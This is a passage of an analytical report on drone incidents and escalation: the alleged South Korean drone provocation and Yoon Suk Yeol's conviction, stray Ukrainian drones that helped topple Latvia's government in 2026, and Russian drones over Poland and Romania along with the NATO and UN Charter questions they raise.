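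Seoul's answers changed as the evidence appeared. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, first issued a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights. After the North published the log, the South's military called the claim "unworthy" of a response, according to CGTN (2024). In January 2025, a month after the failed martial law, the presidential office filed a complaint against 13 opposition lawmakers who had alleged that the National Security Council ordered a drone to Pyongyang. It called their claims "fake news", according to The Korea Times' *NSC files complaint against 13 opposition lawmakers over drone claim* (2025).

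### A pretext for martial law

South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in wartime or a comparable national emergency. Yoon declared it late on 3 December 2024, accusing liberal lawmakers of sympathising with North Korea in a televised speech. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted down martial law, which ended after about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. That November, a special counsel's team appointed under his successor, Lee Jae Myung, indicted him over the drones, as Vaid reported in *South Korea's ex-president Yoon indicted on new charges* (2025).

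The main charge was benefiting the enemy, an offence that covers harm to South Korea's military interests and carries a sentence of three years to life in prison. The prosecutors alleged that Yoon and his aides needed an emergency and, because there was none, tried to get North Korea to create one.

The investigators' best-known evidence is a memo from the phone of Yeo In-hyung, then head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command. Yeo wrote of a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and added that "we must either create instability or exploit instability when it arises." Investigators also had a serving officer's recorded testimony, described in Daum's *Special counsel raids 24 sites*. The officer claimed that subordinates heard from their commander that the order came from "V", apparently the president. According to the officer, they were to hide the operation from the Defence Ministry and the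 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, and to let North Korea detect the drones.

The memo shows that Yeo wanted instability, but not that Yoon ordered the flights. The trial judges concluded that Yeo had only gone along with the plans of Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. They relied more on the timing of the flights than on the memo, as Choi (2026) explained in *The reason former President Yoon received the heavy sentence*. Kim sent drones when North Korea was launching no balloons, and he continued despite the Joint Chiefs' objections. A reply to the balloons would hardly have required stronger measures during a lull. The judges also found that the men had been discussing martial law since September. They refused to admit a notebook kept by a former military intelligence chief, so the conviction does not depend on it.

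Yoon's lawyers answered that the flights were "a legitimate act of self-defense" against the balloons and had nothing to do with martial law. They also argued that he had neither ordered the flights nor approved them afterwards, according to Vaid (2026), in *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north*. The two arguments are compatible if the armed forces planned the operation themselves. Yoon's December speech gives the defence some support, because it focused on the impeachment of officials and on budget cuts rather than any North Korean attack. But Yoon would also have needed other reasons for martial law if he had tried to provoke an attack and failed.

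The lawyers also objected to the trial itself, arguing that prosecuting a military operation weakens national defence, strains the alliance with the United States and helps North Korea. Part of this is plausible. The case confirmed a covert mission that Seoul had refused to discuss, and officers may now hesitate to carry out a lawful secret order. The court tried to limit the damage by hearing most of the evidence behind closed doors. But an acquittal for the sake of secrecy would also have done harm, since any president could then escape scrutiny by calling a political scheme a military operation.

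### Conviction and appeal

On 12 June 2026, the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of benefiting the enemy and abuse of power. It convicted three others with him, and the Seoul High Court reduced all four sentences in December.

| Defendant | Post in October 2024 | Trial, June 2026 | Appeal, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | 30 years | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | 23 years |
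| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae | Head of the Drone Operations Command | 3 years, suspended | 2½ years, suspended |

Kim Yong-dae faced lesser charges, and the trial judges were lenient because he seemed not to know the real purpose of the flights. They did not treat North Korea's restraint as a reason for leniency towards Yoon and the defence minister, because the defendants had contributed nothing to it, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026).

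The appeal judges agreed that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law. They called the attempt to provoke the North "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). But they read the law more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. The danger of an armed clash was not enough by itself, and the prosecutors had not proved that the defendants meant to leak secrets such as the flight path, as 박 (2026) reported in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*. The judges still found that the flights had harmed military interests in various ways, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026). They also treated the two charges as one offence, which helped to shorten the sentence.

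On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether either side would appeal to the Supreme Court. Yoon is separately appealing a life sentence for leading an insurrection, and the High Court is due to rule in that case in January 2027.

Under the narrower reading, any leader who risks a war that does not happen has not committed this crime by taking that risk alone. Prosecutors must show some other damage, such as a drone falling into enemy hands.

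### Why no clash followed

North Korea protested, sent more balloons, displayed the wreck of a drone and threatened force if the flights continued. It has not explained why it went no further, so any account of its reasoning is a guess.

The simplest guess is that North Korea's leaders did not think the leaflets were worth a battle. The drones killed nobody, and Lin-Greenberg argues that a drone offends a state less than a crewed aircraft does. The wreck was also useful as propaganda, and Kim Yo-jong issued a statement mocking Seoul after the release of the flight log. North Korea was sending soldiers to fight for Russia that autumn, which may have made a second confrontation unwelcome. Its leaders may also have suspected that someone in Seoul wanted them to shoot, though no evidence of such a suspicion has emerged.

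The trial judges believed that the Joint Chiefs suspected the defence minister's motives and cooperated with him as little as they could. If the Joint Chiefs had cooperated more, the judges thought, he could have sent drones more often and brought about a clash. Their reluctance may explain why there were so few flights, but not why North Korea tolerated the ones that took place.

North Korea's threats are a poor guide to what it would have done. If the whistleblowers are right, a drone flew on 13 November, after the North had warned that another flight would mean war, and no attack followed. Either the North missed the drone or it decided not to carry out the threat. Outside observers cannot tell which, and the people who sent the drone could not tell either.

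### How a faction can risk a war

Horowitz's definition of crisis stability assumes that both governments want to avoid war. Deterrence also depends on the other side fearing retaliation. If the judges are right about Yoon, North Korea's threats of immediate retaliation gave him a reason to send another flight, because it might provoke the attack he needed.

Leaders staged provocations long before they had drones. In 1939, German agents faked a Polish raid on a radio station at Gleiwitz to help justify invading Poland. Drones make a provocation easier because few people need to take part, and even the head of the Drone Operations Command may not have known what the flights were for. No pilot has to agree to fly over an enemy capital, and with no lost pilot to account for, a ministry can refuse to comment for months. The rubbish balloons also provided a believable military reason for the flights.

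The refusal to comment left South Korean voters and lawmakers unsure whether the drones existed, but it did little to deceive North Korea, which had a wreck within days. If the officer's testimony about deliberate exposure is accurate, the plan was meant to have both effects. North Korea had to notice the drones in order to retaliate, and its retaliation would look unprovoked only if South Koreans doubted that the drones existed.

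As commander-in-chief, Yoon had the authority to give orders to the armed forces, but he and his minister put the country at risk against the advice of its senior officers and without the knowledge of its parliament. Prosecutors told the appeals court that the risk ranged from a local clash to all-out war. The Joint Chiefs' reluctance limited the operation but did not stop it, which suggests that a drone unit small enough to use discreetly is also hard for the rest of a government to restrain.

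### Flights by civilians

A much smaller group apparently caused the next incident. In January 2026 North Korea accused the South of new drone flights, and South Korea's military denied that the drones were its own. Investigators traced the flights to civilians. A court approved the arrest of a graduate student surnamed Oh, and police referred two other suspects to prosecutors without detaining them, according to The Korea Times (2026). The three had made eight test flights around Yeoju, a city south-east of Seoul, between June and November 2025. Oh and one of the others had worked in the presidential spokesperson's office under Yoon in 2022 and later founded a start-up together.

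They may not have acted entirely as private citizens. By 1 April 2026 investigators had referred six people to prosecutors, including an employee of the National Intelligence Service and two army captains, according to ThreatCluster, a site that aggregates security news. The employee allegedly gave Oh about $2,200 towards the drones, and the captains allegedly reviewed footage shot over the North. These allegations do not show that the group wanted to provoke an attack.

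Lee's government investigated the flights and sent suspects to prosecutors within about three months. Yoon's officials had responded to the October 2024 accusations by denying them, staying silent and filing a complaint against lawmakers who repeated them. That record weakened Seoul's position in 2026, because the military's denial sounded much like Kim Yong-hyun's misleading one. The captains' alleged role weakened it further. A defence ministry can honestly deny sending drones and be wrong about what its own officers have been doing, and a hotline to Pyongyang would only transmit the mistaken denial faster.

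## Diverted Ukrainian drones and the fall of Latvia's government, 2026

Unlike the South Korean drones, the drones that brought on Latvia's political crisis in May 2026 did not go where their operators sent them. Ukraine had launched them at targets in Russia, but two hit a fuel depot in eastern Latvia, damaging four empty tanks and hurting nobody. A week later the prime minister of Latvia, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters, resigned. No state had used force in reply to the strike on the depot, so the escalation was political, and it was far out of proportion to the damage. The prime minister was Evika Siliņa.

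### From the March crashes to the resignation

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, the Baltic Sea ports through which Russia exports much of its oil. The route from Ukraine runs north along Latvia's eastern border. Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic’s opening the skies* describes how drones came down in all three Baltic states after an attack on 23 March. One crashed in Lithuania near the Belarusian border, another crashed in Latvia's Krāslava region, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. All three governments blamed Russia's war, and none signalled that it would invoke Article 4 or 5, according to UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?*.

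On 7 May Latvian radar picked up more drones entering from Russia. At about 03:30 people in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, began to report a possible fire at an oil depot. The authorities alerted residents along the border at 04:09, according to Chronicle.lu (2026), and extended the alert to Rēzekne only later. Firefighters put out a smouldering patch of about 30 square metres. Police concluded that two drones had hit the depot and that a third had crossed Latvian airspace and left. NATO jets patrolled for hours, but their rules let pilots fire only after they have seen the target and are certain that no civilian is in danger, as Latvia's Ministry of Defence explained in *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026).

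Siliņa criticised her defence minister, Andris Sprūds, for the late warnings. According to Via Baltica's *Latvia*, she said people would expect accountability from a ministry with a budget of €2 billion. The commander of the armed forces, Kaspars Pudāns, said that the technology for detecting drones had failed. On 10 May Siliņa told Sprūds to step down because anti-drone systems had not arrived fast enough, and he resigned that evening. She took over the ministry temporarily and proposed Raivis Melnis, an army colonel who had advised her informally, as his successor.

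Sprūds belonged to the Progressives, the smallest and most left-wing of the three governing parties. The Progressives accused Siliņa of making him a scapegoat and choosing his replacement without them. The Latvian news agency LETA (2026) reported that on 13 May she offered to present Melnis as the whole coalition's candidate. The Progressives' leader, Andris Šuvajevs, replied that she no longer had his party's nine votes. She resigned the next day, and in Latvia the whole government falls when the prime minister resigns.

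Those nine votes mattered because the government had none to spare. Siliņa's party, New Unity, had 25 of the 100 seats in parliament, the Union of Greens and Farmers had 16, and the Progressives had nine. Together they had 50, one short of a majority, so the government already needed at least one vote from outside, as Hallam (2026) notes in *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones*. Without the Progressives it had 41. Jegelevicius (2026), in *Latvian PM Silina resigns as coalition collapses amid political infighting*, gives the coalition 52 seats, but even then losing the Progressives would have left it eight short of a majority.

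### How a false signal moves a drone

A long-range attack drone usually navigates by satellite. Satellites about 20,000 kilometres up broadcast precise time signals, and the drone's receiver uses the time several of them took to arrive to work out its distance from each satellite, and so its position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a very small change in the apparent delays moves the calculated position a long way. The satellite signals are also faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out.

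Jamming only blocks satellite navigation. The transmitter fills the frequency with noise, the receiver loses its fix, and the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading or from other sensors. Errors in this estimate build up. A drone that flies 5 degrees off course for 450 kilometres ends up about 39 kilometres to one side (450 × tan 5°), which is roughly the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne.

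Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with imitations. Suppose a drone is flying north on its planned route, 20 kilometres inside Russia, and the false signals place it 40 kilometres east of its true position. The autopilot turns west to correct the error. After 40 kilometres the false position is back on the route, so the autopilot turns north again, but the drone is now 20 kilometres inside Latvia. If the drone reports its position to its operators, that position is also false, so they may not notice the error.

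The analyst Mykola Bielieskov explained in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* that Ukraine sends large numbers of drones at once to overload Russian air defences, and that the less protected decoys among them are more vulnerable to spoofing. Taking full control of a drone in flight is much harder, and Advance's *The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang* finds that the public information points to jamming and spoofing instead.

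A navigation error can explain why the drones were over Latvia, but it is a weaker explanation of why two of them hit the same depot, since an ordinary stray drone would more probably have fallen in a field. According to BB.LV's *Why Ukrainian Drones Attacked the Oil Depot in Rezekne* (2026), Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian army's centre for drone systems, suggested that the drones carried software that looks for the kind of target they were programmed to hit, and said that the oil tanks at Rēzekne resemble those in Russia. Nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, the drones were partly autonomous, and the damage came from two errors, a diversion and then a misidentification.

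### Did Russia do it on purpose?

Few people outside Russia doubt that Russian interference threw the drones off course, but Ukraine says Russia diverted them deliberately. On 31 March Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said his country had intelligence showing that Russia was redirecting drones towards the Baltic states and Finland to stir up tension, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). On 10 May he confirmed that the Rēzekne drones were Ukrainian and again blamed deliberate diversion. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But it comes from the government that launched the drones, which has an obvious reason to blame Russia. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys,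 also called the diversion deliberate.

Other officials were more careful. RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia's propaganda* (2026) reported that Estonia's defence ministry said the March drones "either strayed off course or were diverted". Lithuania's State Security Department has studied the Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and considers their main purpose to be protecting Russian sites from drone attack. On this view the crashes are a side effect. A small error can carry a drone flying beside a border across it, and drones that err the other way fall in Russia, where Baltic newspapers do not count them. A cluster of crashes in NATO countries would therefore be expected whether the diversions were deliberate or a side effect.

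The location of the diversion might help show whether Russia intended it. Transmitters that protect a port only need to make drones miss the port. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres south of Ust-Luga, which slightly supports Ukraine's claim that the diversion was deliberate, though Russia may have been protecting something nearer. Flight data from several wrecks would be better evidence, particularly if false signals had placed all the drones too far east by the same distance. For now, interference is very likely and intent is plausible but unproven. If Russia did mean to turn Ukraine's allies against Ukraine, the diversion was close to an attempt at catalytic escalation.

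Russia says the drones were in Latvian airspace deliberately, not diverted there. Hours after Latvia reported them on 7 May, the Russian defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). The story had appeared six weeks earlier, on 26 March, when Mash, a channel on the messaging service Telegram with more than three million followers, announced that the Baltic states had "officially opened their airspace" to Ukrainian drones. Mash argued that the drones could hardly survive an 850-kilometre flight over Russia. Re:Baltica found that Russian state television aired the same claim less than an hour after Mash's post.

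All three Baltic states and Ukraine deny Russia's claim that Ukrainian drones attack it from Baltic territory. The radar tracks of 7 May do not fit the claim either, because drones attacking Russia from Latvia would have been leaving the country, not entering it. On 19 May, Russia's foreign intelligence service said, without offering evidence, that Ukrainian drone troops were already at Latvian bases. It warned that it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were and that NATO membership would not protect the country (The Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026; The Independent, *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones*, 2026). No Russian attack on Latvia followed.

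### Three parties to blame

Some reports on the first day misidentified the drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones enter NATO airspace, one hits oil tank in Latvia* (2026) called them Russian, while Sprūds said they were probably Ukrainian. The next day his ministry announced that it could not confirm their origin until the investigation was complete. But in the same statement it held Russia responsible, on the grounds that Russia had started the war and that its jamming can push Ukrainian drones off course.

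Holding Latvia's government responsible was more reasonable than it sounds, because Ukraine, Russia and Latvia could each be blamed. Ukraine had launched the drones along a route close to friendly countries' borders, Russia had probably pushed them off that route, and Latvia had failed to detect them in time. Each explanation called for a different remedy. After a Romanian jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, told Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible. Latvia had formally protested to Moscow in March over the story about open airspace. But of the officials in the three countries, the Latvian parliament could remove only Latvia's own ministers.

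Sprūds helped his opponents by reversing the official position. Latvian officials first said they had held fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. Sprūds then said that drones must be shot down and that he and the head of the armed forces were responsible for doing so. The original explanation was reasonable, since two drones that hit empty tanks injured nobody, whereas debris from a missile fired over a city might have. The late alerts were harder to excuse, though a minister is only partly responsible for a failure of sensors.

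Now that Ukrainian drones have repeatedly strayed off course, a staged attack is also easier to pass off as an accident. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reports that in August Lithuania warned that Russia might use Ukrainian drones, or fakes, to strike Baltic infrastructure. Investigators who found a Ukrainian model in the wreckage would learn very little about who had sent it.

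### Would the coalition have broken anyway?

Many Latvian observers thought the government was already failing. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre on eastern Europe, traces the collapse to autumn 2025, when a parliamentary debate about leaving the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, set off street protests and divided the coalition. New Unity won 19 per cent of the vote in 2022 but was polling at about 10 per cent by early April, a month before the Rēzekne crash, according to Zduńczyk's *Attempts to form a new government in Latvia* (2026). With an election due on 3 October, every party had a reason to distance itself from its partners. On the morning of Siliņa's resignation, investigators detained her agriculture minister, Armands Krauze, in a corruption case about timber, and one opposition party linked the government's fall to that.

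The corruption case cannot be the main cause, because the Progressives had left the day before. The coalition's older quarrels are a stronger explanation. They explain why dismissing one minister brought down the government, since partners who trusted each other could have quickly agreed on a successor. But the coalition had survived those quarrels for more than six months, as well as the March crash in Krāslava, and Siliņa was still trying to keep it together on 13 May. With less than five months left before the election, an unpopular government might well have lasted until then.

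In Estonia, a drone hit a power station in March and a fighter shot down another drone in May, but Pevkur was still defence minister afterwards. Stray drones alone were not enough to bring a government down. In Latvia they determined when the quarrel happened and what it was about, but the government fell because Siliņa decided to sack Sprūds and name a colonel in his place. She could have kept him or let the Progressives choose the next minister. Somebody chose each step after the first, as in the military crises that Lin-Greenberg and other sceptics of accidental war describe.

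### The election and the drones since

President Edgars Rinkēvičs asked Andris Kulbergs of the opposition United List to form a government. Parliament voted 66 to 25 to approve his four-party cabinet, which included New Unity but not the Progressives, as Chmielewski (2026) reports in *Latvia*. Kulbergs then won the election on 3 October by a wide margin.

| Party | Place in Siliņa's coalition | Seats in May 2026 | Seats won in October |
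|---|---|---|---|
| New Unity | Led it | 25 | 7 |
| Union of Greens and Farmers | Partner | 16 | 0 |
| Progressives | Partner | 9 | 10 |
| United List | Opposition | 13 | 41 |
| Latvia First | Opposition | 8 | 17 |

The party that ended the coalition gained a seat, and the two that stayed with Siliņa lost 34 between them. The drones are not clearly the cause, since New Unity had lost about half its support before the crash. OSW's *Latvian parliamentary election* (2026) attributes Kulbergs's victory mainly to his skill at presenting himself on social media as a competent administrator. The result was mixed for Russia, because Latvia's new leaders support Ukraine as the old ones did, but an alliance that OSW calls pro-Russian entered parliament with 15 seats.

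On 17 November parliament approved Kulbergs's second government by 57 votes to 34, according to Xinhua's *Latvian parliament approves new coalition gov't* (2026). The government consists of the United List and the National Alliance, which together have 51 seats, so a party with ten seats can again deprive it of its majority. Melnis, whose nomination helped break up Siliņa's coalition in May, is defence minister, according to the cabinet list in Daily Baltic's *Latvian parliament to vote on Kulberg’s second government* (2026).

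Another drone crashed on 18 October in Pasvalys district in northern Lithuania, damaging a moving car but not injuring the person inside. Lithuania's prime minister said it was Ukrainian, had come in from Poland and carried explosives, according to nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu* (2026). It had crossed several districts, some of which received no alert, and officials said the warnings were late because the military was still checking whether the threat was real.

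Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised the same day and offered to share what it knew. It had taken three days to confirm that the Rēzekne drones were its own. Its foreign ministry was also less certain about the cause this time, saying only that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone. Lithuanian police added the crash to an existing investigation of possible war crimes in Ukraine, and politicians demanded an explanation for the missing alerts. The drone had come closer to killing someone than the two at Rēzekne, but the immediate political response was much milder.

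On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and people in all three countries received brief warnings to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

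## Russian drones in Poland and Romania, 2025 and 2026

Russian drones have crossed into Poland and Romania dozens of times since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has been less forthcoming about them than Ukraine, which apologised for the drone that crashed in Lithuania in October 2026. Poland and Romania belong to NATO, which has three nuclear-armed members, and Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads. No ally has used force against Russia in return, but NATO pilots now shoot at the drones, and have done so routinely since July 2026.

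### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, drones flew into Poland for about seven hours during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the armed forces had recorded 19 violations of Polish airspace, and officials later put the figure at about 21. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down up to four of the drones. Most of the wreckage came from Gerberas, cheap aircraft that Russia sends ahead of its attack drones to distract Ukrainian air defences, and investigators reported no explosives in it. The most visible damage, to a house in the eastern village of Wyryki, apparently came from a missile that a Polish F-16 had fired at a drone.

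Polish ministers insisted that Russia had sent the drones on purpose. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had thrown the drones off course. President Trump suggested it might have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly contradicted him. *What does Russia's drone hit mean for Romania and NATO?*, a comment by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, says the episode raised suspicions of an open provocation.

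The public evidence does not show whether Russia sent the drones into Poland deliberately. The best argument that it did is their number, since 19 separate malfunctions in one night would be an extraordinary coincidence. But the same false satellite signals could have sent the drones off course together, as seems to have happened to the Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states. Poland's chief of staff also confirmed that Belarus had warned Warsaw about approaching drones, which would be odd for an ally of Russia if Russia wanted to surprise Poland.

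### What Articles 4 and 5 require

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 the same day. Any member can do this when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat, and the others must then discuss the matter but need not act. Members had used the article only seven times before, since the alliance began in 1949. The talks led to Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more fighters and air defences to NATO's eastern border. Estonia made its own request later that month, after accusing Russia of flying three fighter jets in its airspace for about 12 minutes.

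Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. It obliges each ally to help by taking the action it "deems necessary", which may include armed force. Members have invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies have to agree on whether an armed attack has taken place, so a government that wants to invoke Article 5 must persuade them that the act was serious enough and, in practice, deliberate.

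Article 4 is useful partly because Poland could invoke it without proving Russia's intentions or accusing Moscow of starting a war. Poland could still treat the incursion as grave, and Tusk could show voters that he had acted.

Consultation also takes time, which can help when the first reports are wrong. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, said it was Russian. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, still blamed Russia, because Ukraine had been defending itself against a Russian attack. If the allies had retaliated on the first evening, they would probably have punished Russia for a missile it had not fired.

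### Four minutes over Galați

Galați is a Romanian city on the Danube, near the Ukrainian port of Reni, which Russia often attacks. In the early hours of 29 May 2026, a Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, crossed into Romania during an attack in which Russia launched 232 drones and a ballistic missile at Ukraine. Romanian radar followed the drone to the southern part of Galați, where it hit the top of a ten-storey apartment building and started a fire. The strike slightly injured a woman and a child, and more than 70 people had to leave the building.

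The drone spent about four minutes in Romanian airspace before impact. At a Geran-2's cruising speed of roughly 180 kilometres an hour, it would have covered about 12 kilometres in that time. A 2025 law allowed the Romanian army to shoot down drones as a last resort, and two F-16s and a helicopter were already flying with permission to fire. But the army said that they could not engage the drone in that time so close to towns on the border. A pilot had to find a small, slow aircraft at night, identify it, and choose a moment when neither the missile nor the wreckage would fall on a house.

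Russian drones had not hurt anyone in Romania until 29 May, though ACLED counted more than three dozen earlier cases in which they had entered Romanian airspace or fallen on Romanian soil. A month before, a drone had damaged a workshop in Galați, and the authorities evacuated over 500 people while experts defused the drone's explosive charge.

Romanian leaders described the crash differently on the same day. President Nicușor Dan called it an "assault" and said there was no doubt who was behind it. The foreign ministry accused Russia of "grave and irresponsible escalation" (Ford, Majumdar and Hubenko, *Romania*, 2026). But General Gheorghe Maxim, the acting head of the joint staff, told reporters that the incident "is not an attack from Russia against Romania" (Associated Press, *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2*, 2026). The statements are compatible,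 because Dan was blaming Russia for launching the drone, while Maxim was denying that Russia had aimed it at Romania. Maxim's denial kept the crash well below the threshold for invoking NATO's Article 5.

Romania closed the Russian consulate in the port of Constanța, asked its allies to speed up deliveries of anti-drone equipment, and hurried to sign a contract for new systems under an EU defence programme. France and Austria summoned their Russian ambassadors. NATO members talked informally but planned no official meeting for that day, although Romania could have requested one under Article 4.

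Vladimir Putin asked how anyone could know the drone was Russian before experts had examined it. He pointed to the Baltic states, where people had first blamed Russia for drones that turned out to be someone else's. He was right about some of the early reports from Rēzekne. It is much harder to explain how a Ukrainian drone fired at Russia would reach an apartment building in Galați, in the opposite direction, during a Russian raid on the Danube. Still, the misidentified drones in the Baltic had given Putin a plausible-sounding reply that he could use again after any future crash.

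### Can an accident be a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can break this rule without meaning to. On an objective reading, only the act and its effects count, so a drone that wrecks a building in another country may be a use of force whatever its operator wanted. On a subjective reading, the state must have had a certain attitude, such as an intention to harm. In *Drones Over Europe*, van Benthem and Schmitt (2026) apply both readings to the Galați crash, citing the legal scholar Russell Buchan for the objective one. They lean towards the subjective reading but find no clear answer.

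Their argument starts with the wording of the Charter, which prohibits force "against" a state. The word suggests that someone directs the force at an opponent. They then look at how courts have treated related terms. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice considered American complaints about attacks on shipping during the Iran–Iraq War. It observed that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the particular ship it hit, and that nobody had shown that a mine had been laid to harm a particular American-escorted vessel. The Charter's drafters had also just lived through a world war that began with deliberate invasions.

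None of this is conclusive, as van Benthem and Schmitt acknowledge. The court was discussing armed attack, which is graver than a use of force and could require intent even if a use of force does not. Some lawyers think the court was wrong even about armed attacks. States have condemned unintended harm as a breach of Article 2(4) in some cases but not in others. By June no state had accused Russia of an illegal use of force over Galați, but governments may stay silent to calm a crisis even when they think a use of force was illegal.

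A middle position would require only recklessness, meaning that a state knew the risk and took it anyway. This is attractive in the Romanian case, since Russia has launched drones at the Danube ports for years and knows that some of them cross the river. Australia's official position on cyberattacks is similar, as it considers effects a state "intended or reasonably expected". But van Benthem and Schmitt show that this standard could also count against Ukraine. Ukrainian jamming sometimes deflects Russian drones into NATO countries, and Russian jamming sometimes deflects Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. If foreseeing the risk were enough, Ukraine might be using force against Latvia each time it attacked a Russian port, or even against Poland when it fired air-defence missiles near the border to protect its own cities.

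A companion article in the online law journal Just Security argues that Russia can be responsible for Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace if they would not have been there without Russian interference, and that it makes no legal difference who built them. The argument is reasonable, but in Romania it could make Ukraine partly responsible for a Russian drone that Ukrainian jamming had pushed across the Danube.

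The dispute matters for Article 5 because the NATO treaty bases collective defence on the right under the UN Charter to respond to an armed attack. If an accidental crash is not a use of force, it can hardly be an armed attack. This inference is not certain, because van Benthem and Schmitt leave open whether a state may defend itself against unintended force. They also stress that a state can break other rules by accident, including the duty to respect its neighbours' sovereignty, and may then owe compensation.

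The legal test and the political one could easily produce different results. In Galați, two people suffered minor injuries and more than 70 had to leave their building. If the same drone had killed 40 of them, Russia's intention, and so the result under the subjective reading of the law, would have been the same. But Dan would have faced far more pressure, and an official who repeated Maxim's reassurance might have lost his job.

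### From watching to shooting

Romania first shot down a drone on 24 July 2026, less than two months after the crash in Galați, and shot down another on each of the next two days. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Romania hardt ut mot Russland etter ny nedskyting av drone* reports that the third fell into the Black Sea five minutes after crossing the border, so the pilot had about as much time as the pilots over Galați but could fire over open water. Romania summoned the Russian ambassador. On 16 August it shot down a fourth drone, which had entered from Moldova about 24 kilometres north of Galați, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026). Greet (2026), in *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace*, describes two more shot down on 17 October. They were probably Geran-4s, a jet-powered model, and the first was shot down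 after only about two minutes in Romanian airspace. Zoria (2026), in *Romania downs two Russian jet drones near Sulina*, notes that Romania had already asked its allies for a special session on Black Sea security, which was due days later.

NATO fighters have patrolled the airspace of the Baltic states since 2004, because the three countries have none of their own, but for two decades they did little more than identify and escort Russian military planes. Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* counts only two occasions in 22 years on which the mission opened fire, both in the spring of 2026. At a summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, allies agreed to turn air policing into air defence. Lithuania's president said that pilots would be able to destroy "objects that pose a threat", Sytas reported for Reuters. The Estonian Ministry of Defence gave 1 August as the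 starting date.

According to Grosswald, the decision also moved the authority to fire from national capitals to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, though countries may still restrict what their own jets do. This saves time because no minister has to be consulted first, but it also gives governments less opportunity to stop a mistake. The stakes are modest while the targets are drones, but they would be much higher if a pilot had to decide whether to fire on a Russian bomber.

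| Date | Where | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 September 2025 | Poland | Russian | Up to four shot down |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | Stray Ukrainian | One shot down |
| 8 June 2026 | Latvia | Stray Ukrainian | One shot down |
| 24–26 July 2026 | Romania | Suspected Russian | Three shot down |
| August 2026 | Latvia | Stray Ukrainian | Shot down |
| 16 August 2026 | Romania | Suspected Russian | One shot down |
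| 15 September 2026 | Lithuania | Origin unknown at the time | One shot down |
| 17 October 2026 | Romania | Suspected Russian | Two shot down |
| 11 November 2026 | Lithuania | Possibly stray Ukrainian | Two failed attempts |

The first drones that the Baltic mission targeted belonged to Ukraine, which NATO supports. Misattribution does little harm when a pilot is deciding whether to shoot a drone down, because the pilot can judge that it may crash into a town without knowing who launched it. It becomes dangerous when a government wants to punish the sender.

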